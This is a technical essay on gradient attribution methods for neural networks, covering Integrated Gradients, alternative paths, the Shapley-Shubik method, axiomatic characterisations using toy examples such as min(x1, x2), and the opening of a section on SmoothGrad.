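# What straight-line gradient attribution misses, and whether averaging over noise or random paths recovers it

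## How gradient attribution works, from a single point to a segment

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the input's features, with one number per feature. Features might be the pixels of a photograph or the words or word fragments (tokens) of a sentence. A feature's number is positive if it pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Gradient-based methods compute these numbers from derivatives of the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the best known of these methods, Integrated Gradients (IG).

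People use attributions mostly to check what a model relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and it credited a few pixels that seem to be lesions. They also applied it to a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, and found that the model wrongly took the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

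### The gradient, and where it goes flat

The network is a function $F$ that takes $n$ numbers, or features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a goldfish. The partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes as $x_i$ alone changes. If it equals 3, raising $x_i$ by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.003. The gradient is the list of all $n$ partial derivatives.

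Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for every feature in one forward and one backward pass through the model, however many features there are. One such pair of passes is a gradient evaluation, the unit of computation used from here on. The obvious alternative is to blank out the features one at a time and rerun the model for each. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports that this can take hours for a single image.

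For a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients and is the same everywhere. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A network made only of linear layers and ReLUs divides its input space into linear regions, and the gradient is constant inside each one. The gradient at an input therefore describes exactly how the output changes within that input's region, but gives no information about neighboring regions.

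That becomes a problem when the input sits in a flat region. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises with slope 1 from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1 because the ReLU outputs 0. If the input to explain is $x = 2$, the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$, and all of that increase must be attributed to $x$ because it is the only feature. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value, a common refinement, also gives 0.

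This flatness around the input is called saturation, and even partial saturation can make the gradient understate a feature's effect. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, with the smooth function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. At $x = 1$, the output is about 0.993 higher than at 0, but the gradient is only about 0.034. Similarly, when a classifier is already almost certain of its answer, no small change to a pixel can add much to its confidence.

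To rule out this failure, Sundararajan and colleagues propose a requirement called Sensitivity, which the plain gradient violates: if two inputs differ in a single feature and the model's outputs differ too, that feature must receive some credit.

### Adding a reference point

To say that the output "rose by 1", we need a second input to compare with. This reference point, often called the baseline, stands for "nothing present". Sundararajan and colleagues liken this to assigning blame, where people compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They use a black image as the baseline for images, and for text they replace each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) with a vector of zeros.

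They also advise checking that the model's output at the reference point is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself and not a difference that is hard to interpret. The reference point should also contain no signal, which a low score doesn't guarantee. For example, someone could alter a photograph of a microscope until the model's score for "elephant" is zero, but if that photograph were the reference point, the attributions would partly reflect it.

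Write $x'$ for the reference point. IG takes the straight segment from $x'$ to $x$ and accumulates the gradient along it:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves from the reference point to the input. If the reference is a black image, the points in between are copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to full. The integral is the average of the partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ over those copies, and the factor in front is the feature's total change from reference to input.

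In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the segment and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 1/2. IG multiplies this by the feature's change of 2 to get a credit of 1, which is correct.

A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a real network, so it takes $m$ evenly spaced points and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

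With $m = 1$, the only point is the input itself, so the estimate for the ReLU example is again 0. With $m = 5$, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Two of them lie on the slope, so the estimate is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. With $m = 25$, twelve points lie on the slope and the estimate is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They reported that a translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear. Each step requires one gradient evaluation, so IG takes tens to hundreds of times as much computation as a plain gradient.

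### Why the credits add up

IG's attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the reference point. This property is completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the segment. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over features of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of $g'$ from 0 to 1 is $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$.

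Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic. If the computed attributions do not add up to the difference in output, $m$ is too small. But completeness fixes only the total, not how it should be split.

The same argument works for any smooth route between the two points. Let $\gamma$ be a path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. A path method gives feature $i$ the credit

$$\mathrm{PathIG}^{\gamma}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

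and IG is the case where $\gamma$ is straight. The total is the same for every path, but the split is not. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, have a neat picture of this for $F = x_1 x_2$, going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The credit of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the credit of $x_2$ is the area above it, inside a square of area 1. The straight path cuts the square in half and each feature gets 1/2. A path that raises $x_1$ all the way and only then $x_2$ runs along the bottom and right edges, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1.

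Moving the reference point can have the same effect. Sarpong and Commey apply IG to the same product at the same input, but start from $(1,0)$. Only $x_2$ changes along that segment, so IG assigns it the entire attribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues favor the straight path because it is the simplest and, they argue, the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. If swapping two features never changes the output, and both have the same value at the start and the same value at the end, they should get equal credit. Lerma and Lucas found the uniqueness claim too strong, and constructed a rule that meets this condition as worded but bends the path whenever the two features' values differ at the start or at the end. They admit that the rule is artificial, and see no reason to give up straight lines without some justification. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated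 Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies IG with the Aumann–Shapley rule, used in economics to divide a joint cost among those who cause it.

Lerma and Lucas also repaired the proof of completeness. The original proof assumed only that $F$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. That is too weak, because Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and still climbs even though its derivative is 0 at almost every point. Their proof requires $F$ to be Lipschitz, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved, and differentiable at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail on particular segments. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no partial derivatives on the line $x_1 = x_2$, which contains the whole segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

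Leaving the straight line can also violate Sensitivity if the new path is not monotone. On a monotone path, each feature only rises or only falls. If just one feature differs between the reference point and the input, the others stay fixed and that feature receives the whole change in output. On a non-monotone path, the other features can change and then return to their original values, receiving some of the attribution along the way. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) therefore concludes that completeness guarantees Sensitivity for monotone paths but not for path methods in general.

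### Local, global, and how much of the input space a method covers

Ancona and colleagues classify the plain gradient as a local attribution, which describes how the output responds to infinitesimal changes around the input, and IG as a global attribution, which describes a feature's marginal effect relative to a reference point.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between local and global attribution with a model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The local attributions are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If someone invested \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second, the global attributions, measured relative to investing nothing, are \$105,000 and \$10,000. The two kinds of attribution rank the investments in opposite orders, and both are correct. Ancona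 and colleagues think that an explanation usually calls for global attribution, and that local attribution suits tasks such as finding the smallest change to an image that will fool a classifier.

Here "global" has the sense that Ancona and colleagues gave it. Much of the literature instead uses the word for explanations of a whole model over a whole dataset. Sarpong and Commey, for example, classify every path method as local, including IG, because each explains a single prediction. Their example of a global method is SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance among its features.

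Attribution methods differ in scope, which is how far from the input they go, and in coverage, which is the set of inputs where they evaluate the gradient. A plain gradient has almost no scope and covers one point. IG's scope extends to the reference point, but it covers only a few dozen or a few hundred points on one segment, in a space that has 10,000 dimensions for a 100-by-100 greyscale image. Two models with the same outputs on the segment and in a narrow tube around it get identical IG attributions, however much they differ elsewhere.

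The points IG does evaluate may also be off-distribution. A half-faded photograph, for example, is unlike anything in the training data, and nothing in training constrains the gradient there.

### How researchers test an attribution

Nobody knows the true credit for each feature, so the usual tests rank the features by attribution, alter them in that order and measure how the model's output changes. These tests use only the order, so doubling every attribution value would not affect the scores.

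*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the deletion and insertion scores for images. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant value, starting with the most important, and measures the area under the curve of the model's probability for its original answer. A low area is good because the probability should fall sharply early on. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores pixels in the same order, so a high area is good.

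*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers the deletion score to the insertion score, arguing that deletion tests the model close to the actual image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary reference image far away.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", addresses the objection that both scores may penalise a model for failing on altered images only because its training data contained none. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new model from scratch on the altered images and measures how much accuracy drops. A larger drop means a better ranking. The drawbacks are the extra computing and that the tested model is no longer the one that produced the attributions.

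For text, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines two measures based on the probability the model assigns to its original answer. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that probability when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept, and should be small. Both depend on how many tokens count as top-ranked, so DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

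## A two-variable function where the straight line gives one input no credit

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ returns the smaller of two numbers. For example, a shop with $x_1$ left gloves and $x_2$ right gloves can sell $\min(x_1, x_2)$ pairs. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this function with $(0,0)$ as the reference point and $(1,3)$ as the input. One left glove and three right gloves make one pair, so the output rises from 0 to 1, leaving one unit of credit to divide between the two inputs.

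The function is also a very small ReLU network, because $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The line $x_1 = x_2$ separates its two linear regions. The output is $x_1$ with gradient $(1, 0)$ where $x_1$ is smaller, and $x_2$ with gradient $(0, 1)$ where $x_2$ is smaller.

### Different routes, different splits

The segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$ consists of the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. At every point after the start, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so the gradient is $(1,0)$. IG multiplies these slopes by the changes in the features, 1 and 3, and gets $(1, 0)$. The left glove receives all the credit and the right gloves receive none, although the shop could not sell a pair without them.

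Now suppose the features change one at a time. The feature that changes last gets all the credit. If $x_1$ goes first, the path runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and then to $(1,3)$. The output stays at 0 while $x_1$ rises, because there are still no right gloves. It then climbs from 0 to 1 as $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 as $x_2$ rises to 3, so the credits are $(0, 1)$. If $x_2$ goes first, the output stays at 0 until $x_1$ starts to rise, so the credits are $(1, 0)$.

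Averaging the two orders gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. This is the Shapley-Shubik method, another rule from the economics of cost sharing. With $n$ features, it averages over all $n!$ orders in which they can switch from their reference values to their actual values.

Routes with more turns give other splits. For example, raising $x_1$ to 0.3, then $x_2$ to 3, then $x_1$ the rest of the way gives credits of $(0.7, 0.3)$. Replacing 0.3 with any number $c$ between 0 and 1 gives $(1-c, c)$. These splits all sum to 1, so they all pass the completeness check, and a user couldn't tell from the total that IG had given $x_2$ no credit where another route would have given it all the credit.

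IG and Shapley-Shubik are closely related, despite the different numbers they give here. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) connect them in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* by dividing each feature's change into $m$ equal steps, treating each step as a separate feature, and averaging over all orders of the steps. With $m = 1$, this is Shapley-Shubik. As $m$ grows, almost all orders produce paths close to the straight line, and for a smooth function the result approaches IG.

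In the glove example with $m = 2$, $x_1$ rises in steps of 0.5 and $x_2$ in steps of 1.5. The first step of $x_2$ takes it above any value that $x_1$ will reach, so $x_2$ can earn credit only on that step, and only for the steps that $x_1$ has already taken. On average, $x_1$ takes 2/3 of a step before $x_2$ takes its first, and each step of $x_1$ is worth 0.5, so $x_2$ gets 1/3. With $m = 3$ it gets 1/4, and its share keeps shrinking toward 0 as $m$ grows.

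Sundararajan and Najmi also discuss $\min$ itself, at the input $(5, 1)$. They correctly report that IG gives all the credit to $x_2$, but the values they report for their version of Shapley-Shubik, 2.5 for $x_1$ and −1.5 for $x_2$, do not follow from their own definition. The output is 0 at both $(5,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so each feature adds 1 if it comes last and 0 if it comes first, and the average is again $(1/2, 1/2)$. The error matters because they explain the −1.5 by saying that $x_2$ pulls the minimum down, and neither feature does that relative to a reference point of zero.

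### Adding up linear regions

The same bookkeeping works for any ReLU network. Inside a linear region $j$ the gradient is a constant list of weights $w^{(j)}$, so the path integral reduces to a sum. Let $d_i^{(j)}$ be the distance that feature $i$ moves while the path is inside region $j$, counted as negative if the feature falls. Then

$$\mathrm{PathIG}^{\gamma}_i(x) = \sum_j w_i^{(j)}\, d_i^{(j)}$$

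On the route that moves $x_1$ first, $x_1$ moves by 1 where its weight is 0. Then $x_2$ moves by 1 where its weight is 1 and by 2 where its weight is 0. The sums are again 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

Jeon, Jeong and Choi, in *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, print a slightly different formula. They divide each distance by the total distance that the feature moves:

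$$\sum_j w_i^{(j)}\, \frac{d_i^{(j)}}{\sum_{j'} d_i^{(j')}}$$

This cannot be the credit, because on the same route the formula gives $x_1$ a value of 0 and $x_2$ a value of $1/3$, since $x_2$ moves by 3 in total. The sum is $1/3$, while completeness requires 1. The formula computes the feature's average slope along the path, which still has to be multiplied by the feature's total change. The error does not show on the straight segment in this example, because $x_1$ moves by exactly 1 and the weight of $x_2$ is 0 throughout. Jeon and colleagues define their actual method, which averages over many random routes, with the ordinary path integral, so the extra denominator affects only their explanation.

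Their main point still holds after the correction. A network needs many linear regions to represent complicated functions, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, two routes between the same endpoints will mostly cross different regions. Each route therefore adds up a different set of weights, and a region it does not cross contributes nothing, whatever its weights are.

To see how much this can hide, take the family of functions

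$$h_k(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

With $k = 1$, this is $\min(x_1, x_2)$. With $k = 0$, it is $x_1$, which ignores the second feature. With $k = 50$, the output falls steeply once $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$. All of these functions equal $x_1$ wherever $x_1 \le x_2$, including the whole segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$.

| $k$ | Output at $(1,3)$ | Output at $(1,0)$ | IG | Average of the two orders |
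|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1/2, 1/2)$ |
| 50 | 1 | −49 | $(1, 0)$ | $(-24, 25)$ |

IG returns $(1,0)$ for every $k$, so a user could not tell from the attribution alone whether the model never uses $x_2$ or its output collapses when $x_2$ is missing. Averaging the attributions from the two orders gives $(1 - k/2,\ k/2)$, which depends on $k$ only because one of the two routes passes through the region where $x_1 > x_2$. The route that moves $x_2$ first stays out of that region and gives $(1,0)$ for every $k$, just like the straight line. A bent path therefore helps only if it passes through the region that matters, and a user who does not already know the model cannot tell which region that is.

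### When the gradients are there but cancel

A feature can also get zero credit even though its gradient is large along parts of the path. An example is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, with $(0,0)$ as the reference point and $(1,1)$ as the input. For features that are 0 or 1, the output is 1 if exactly one feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. The function behaves like a lamp with two switches, where flipping either one turns the lamp on and flipping both leaves it off.

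The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - 2x_2$. On the segment both features equal $\alpha$, so the slope falls steadily from 1 to −1, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0$$

The calculation for $x_2$ is the same, so IG gives $(0, 0)$. Along the path, the output rises to 1/2 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0.

Moving the features one at a time gives $(1, -1)$ if $x_1$ goes first, because $x_1$ turns the lamp on and $x_2$ then turns it off. The opposite order gives $(-1, 1)$. The average over the two orders is $(0, 0)$ again, so Shapley-Shubik does no better than IG here.

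Averaging over more paths would not help either. In the picture from Lerma and Lucas, the product $x_1x_2$ gives $x_1$ a credit equal to the area $A$ under the path. In the lamp function, the term $x_1$ adds 1 to the credit of $x_1$ and the term $-2x_1x_2$ subtracts $2A$, which leaves $1 - 2A$. The credit of $x_2$ is $2A - 1$. If random paths favor neither feature, their average area is 1/2, so both average credits are zero. Any complete method that treats interchangeable features alike must also return $(0, 0)$, because the total is 0 and the two shares must be equal.

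The routes differ in their individual results. The credit of $x_1$ is +1 in one order and −1 in the other. In these attributions, only this difference shows that the features interact, and averaging removes it.

The two kinds of zero differ in whether the gradients IG already computes can show that the input matters. In the lamp example they can, because the slope in $x_1$ changes sign halfway along the segment. Averaging its absolute value would give 1/2 instead of 0 without computing any more gradients. In the gloves example, the slope in $x_2$ is 0 at every point of the segment after the start, so showing that $x_2$ matters requires evaluating the model off the segment.

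Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that IG does not address interactions between features. IG still divides the credit for an interaction by a definite rule, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives for products of powers. With a reference point of zero, each feature's share of the product's value is proportional to its exponent. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, $x_1$ gets 100/101 of the credit and $x_2$ gets 1/101, while Shapley-Shubik gives each of them half. In $-2x_1x_2$ the exponents are equal, so each feature gets $-1$, which cancels the 1 it gets from its own term.

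### Is zero the wrong answer for the gloves?

Sundararajan and colleagues gave both results for the input $(1,3)$ and wrote that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Sundararajan and Najmi reached much the same view three years later.

The attribution $(1, 0)$ is defensible because the single left glove limits the number of pairs. A fourth right glove would add nothing, and the shop could lose two of the three it has without losing a sale. If someone wants to know which feature to increase, $x_1$ is the correct answer. But a reader could also take the zero to mean that $x_2$ is irrelevant, which is false, since removing $x_2$ takes the output to 0. IG's zero means only that small changes to $x_2$ would not have affected the output at any stage as both features grew in proportion.

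Sundararajan and colleagues had two further objections to Shapley-Shubik, both of which concern real networks more than toy functions. First, it requires too much computation. A 100-by-100 image has an astronomical number of possible feature orders, and even one order takes 10,000 calls to the model, far more than IG needs. Second, switching features one at a time creates inputs that are part photograph and part black pixels. They speculated that some of these mixtures are off-distribution and could produce misleading attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly prefer IG's dimmed copies of the photograph.

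How much this matters depends on the training data, which can't be determined from the function alone. If $x_1$ never exceeds $x_2$ in any training input, then training did not constrain $k$ in the functions above, and the change in attribution from $(1,0)$ to $(-24, 25)$ comes from an arbitrary value of $k$. If inputs with $x_1 > x_2$ are common, the same change reflects something real about how the model behaves.

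One objection to IG doesn't depend on any judgment about data. With $x_2$ fixed at 3, raising $x_1$ from 2.9 to 3.1 increases the output from 2.9 to 3, but IG's credit for $x_1$ drops from 2.9 to 0 because the segment moves to the other side of the line $x_1 = x_2$. Under Shapley-Shubik, the credit rises from 1.45 to 1.5. Shapley-Shubik satisfies the property that Sundararajan and Najmi list as Demand Monotonicity, but IG does not. This property requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature does not reduce its credit.

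The jump is an instance of a more general problem. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proved that for networks with ReLU or max units, IG's attributions may change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. If the model's gradient changes at a limited rate, so do the attributions.

### What the axioms rule out

People usually argue that one split is better than another by listing properties that any fair split should have and checking which methods have them. Friedman proved the central theorem in economics, where the "features" are customers' demands and the "output" is the cost of meeting them. *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing* states that any additive rule that charges nothing to a customer whose demand does not affect the cost is a weighted average of path methods, possibly over infinitely many paths. "Additive" means that if the cost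 is the sum of two separate costs, each customer's share is the sum of their shares of the two. Friedman (2004) then gave a direct proof in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*.

For the gloves, Friedman's theorem allows every split of the credit from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. IG uses a single path, Shapley-Shubik averages two paths, and routes with an extra turn give the splits in between.

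Sundararajan and colleagues cited the theorem as proof that path methods are the only attribution methods with four properties: they are complete, they are linear (the additive property extended to weighted sums), they give no credit to a feature the model does not use, and they depend only on the function, not on how a network implements it. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that this leaves out Friedman's conditions, which are that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative credits have to be allowed, which also allows paths that double back.

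In the gloves example, suppose the path raises $x_1$ to 2, past its final value of 1, then raises $x_2$ to 3, and then lowers $x_1$ back to 1. The output rises to 2 as $x_2$ increases and falls to 1 as $x_1$ decreases, so the credits are $(-1, 2)$. They add up to 1, and the method has all four properties. But $x_1$ gets negative credit even though increasing it never lowers the output, which could not happen with any average of monotone paths.

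Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding a property called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if no feature can lower the output by moving from its reference value toward its actual value, then no feature may get negative credit. The methods that qualify are then exactly the averages over monotone paths, for smooth models and, with some care about kinks, for ReLU networks too. This rules out $(-1, 2)$ but still allows both $(1, 0)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$.

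### What symmetry can and cannot settle

Sundararajan and colleagues singled out the straight path by requiring symmetry, which means that interchangeable features get equal credit. Their proof considers a route to $(1,1)$ on which $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ for a while. They construct a symmetric function that behaves like a product during that stretch and is constant before and after it. In a product, the slope for each feature is the value of the other, so $x_2$ has the steeper slope while it is smaller and ends up with more credit. Only a path that keeps the two features equal throughout avoids this.

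The argument is sound for inputs like $(1,1)$. At $(1,3)$ the two features have different values, so symmetry requires nothing. This is the gap that Lerma and Lucas found, and for the gloves it is not a technicality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give another rule for choosing paths that preserves symmetry and never doubles back. With a reference point of zero, it moves feature $i$ along

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i\, t^{\,x_i^2}$$

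If both features end at the same value, the path is straight. For the input $(1, 3)$, however, $x_1$ follows $t$ and $x_2$ follows $3t^9$, which stays close to zero for most of the path and then rises steeply. Until $t$ reaches about 0.87, $x_2$ is the smaller value and gets the credit, so the result is roughly $(0.13, 0.87)$. A symmetric path method can thus nearly reverse IG's answer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger form of symmetry that covers features with unequal values, and found that it still does not single out the straight path.

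At the input $(1,1)$, the two gloves are interchangeable and should get 1/2 each, but IG is undefined because the segment runs along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where $\min$, like $\max$, has no gradient. A program that treats the slope of a ReLU at 0 as 0 would return $(1, 0)$ for $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $(0, 1)$ for $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, although both expressions equal $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation such as softplus fixes this case. The slope of softplus at 0 is 1/2 however sharp the approximation is, so IG gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. Kinks also arise in economics, where *Cost sharing* (Haimanko, 2001) proved that exactly one allocation rule for piecewise linear cost functions satisfies a standard set of axioms.

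According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the missing condition is that attributions should not depend on units. If a model takes a temperature as input, the temperature's attribution should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. They prove that IG is the only monotone path method that has this property and preserves symmetry.

To see why, suppose the shop counts right gloves in packs of three. The input $(1,3)$ then becomes $(1,1)$, and symmetry requires the path to $(1,1)$ to be straight. The shop's function is no longer symmetric when it counts in packs, but this doesn't matter because a path method uses the same path for every function. Converting the packs back to single gloves stretches this diagonal into the straight segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$.

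Shapley-Shubik also has both of these properties. The theorem excludes it only because it averages over several paths, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say they consider only single paths because these require the least computation. That is a fair reason to use IG, but it is not evidence that $(1, 0)$ is the better answer.

A different property, Proportionality, does separate the two methods. It requires credits to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference point is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi use $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input $(5, 1)$, where the output is 216. IG gives credits of 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while Shapley-Shubik gives 170 and 46. They argued that, among methods with certain properties that both share, only IG satisfies Proportionality and only Shapley-Shubik satisfies Demand Monotonicity.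 Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, had already linked properties to methods in this way for cost sharing, where Demand Monotonicity and independence of units lead to methods based on orders.

Lundstrom and colleagues found the same flaw here as in the earlier use of Friedman's theorem, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn supply a corrected version for IG. It shows that IG is the only method, among all attribution methods and not just single-path ones, that is linear, complete and independent of units and also satisfies non-decreasing positivity and Proportionality. Proportionality is the least convincing of these conditions. It makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund, because their dollars are interchangeable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for machine learning, and it is hard to see why the brightness of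 two pixels should be interchangeable. They also think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, because cost-sharing theory already has impossibility theorems of this kind.

### The argument from coordinates

Work on the inside of neural networks offers a more persuasive case for the straight line. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post by an AI safety organization, considers attributions from one hidden layer to another. A hidden layer's activity is a list of numbers measured along a set of axes, but rotated axes often describe the same activity just as well. The post argues that an attribution method should behave sensibly when we rotate the axes.

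We can always rotate the axes so that one points straight from the reference point to the actual activity. The other coordinates are then zero at both ends. According to Apollo Research, the coordinate along that axis should receive all the credit, because the others are not active. The post combines this requirement with Friedman's theorem to conclude that every path in the average must be the straight one. On any other path, some coordinate that is zero at both ends would change along the way and pick up credit.

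The glove example can also be treated as a layer with two numbers. One new axis, $u$, points from $(0,0)$ toward $(1,3)$, and the other, $v$, points at right angles to it, toward $(3,-1)$. On the straight segment to the input, $v$ stays at 0, so IG gives the whole unit of credit to $u$. On the route that moves $x_1$ first, $v$ rises and then returns to 0, and adding up slope times distance gives −0.8 to $v$ and 1.8 to $u$. The route that moves $x_2$ first gives $v$ a credit of 0, so $v$ gets an average of −0.4 over the two orders, even though it is 0 at both ends of each route.

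This counts against Shapley-Shubik only if its routes stay fixed when the axes rotate. If we instead reapply the method to $u$ and $v$, only $u$ changes, so there is nothing to reorder and $u$ gets all the credit. The same holds for any monotone path in the new coordinates, because $v$ starts and ends at 0 and so cannot change along the way. The requirement therefore counts against these methods only if we also require a method to use the same route whatever axes we choose. That is reasonable for a hidden layer without preferred axes, and the straight line satisfies it.

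The argument is much less compelling for inputs. Left gloves and right gloves are different things, and so are two pixels or two words. We don't need an explanation in terms of "three left gloves minus one right glove", so a method that treats the original features as special is using real information. Apollo Research makes the argument for hidden layers, and adds that it has no principled way to choose the reference point there, which could be zero or the average activity over a dataset.

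One commenter on the post raised a more basic objection and doubted that completeness is worth having. The gloves show why someone might think so. Removing the left glove leaves the shop with one fewer pair, and so does removing all the right gloves. If credit meant the loss from removing a feature, the answer would be $(1, 1)$, which sums to 2 although the output is only 1. Completeness requires the credits to sum to 1, and IG, Shapley-Shubik and the curved paths divide that total in different ways. Someone replied in defense of completeness that numbers without some such limit would hardly count as attributions.

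## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

In the glove example, IG gave $x_2$ no credit because the gradient in $x_2$ is zero all along the segment. One way to sample gradients off the segment is to move away from the input in random directions and compute the gradient there. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that does this, but its purpose was to make heatmaps less grainy.

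SmoothGrad adds independent Gaussian noise to every feature, computes the gradient at the noisy copy, and averages over $n$ such copies:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each feature. The method needs no reference point or path, and each noisy copy takes one gradient evaluation.

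### Motive, settings and evidence

A heatmap of an image classifier's gradient usually looks speckled, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckles come from sharp fluctuations in the gradient over tiny distances, rather than from pixels that matter to the model. To check, they drew one noise pattern with a standard deviation of 0.01 and added it to a photograph in small steps. The resulting images all look the same to a person, and the model classified every one correctly. Yet the partial derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. They argued that when the gradient fluctuates this much, its average over a neighborhood is more meaningful than its value at one point.

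SmoothGrad expresses the noise level as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. For Inception v3, an image classifier, 10% to 20% noise gave the best balance between a clean map and a recognizable object, though the ideal level varied from image to image. Using more than 50 copies made little further difference. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with 5% to 20% noise and about 50 samples.

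Smilkov and colleagues evaluated SmoothGrad by eye and ran no quantitative test, because there was no ground truth to compare with. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of IG or the plain gradient, meaning that the highlights fell more on the object than on the background. The improvement was largest for objects against a uniform background. In images with two recognizable objects, such as a cat and a dog, they also found that SmoothGrad separated the evidence for the two classes better than the other methods did.

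Where a person sees the object is weak evidence of which pixels the model uses, so a tidier map could be less accurate. Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation a conjecture and noted that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. Hooker and colleagues later tested SmoothGrad with ROAR and found that it did no better than the plain gradient.

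### The average is the gradient of a blurred model

SmoothGrad does have an exact meaning. Define a blurred model whose output at $x$ is the original model's average output over noisy copies of $x$:

$$\tilde F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

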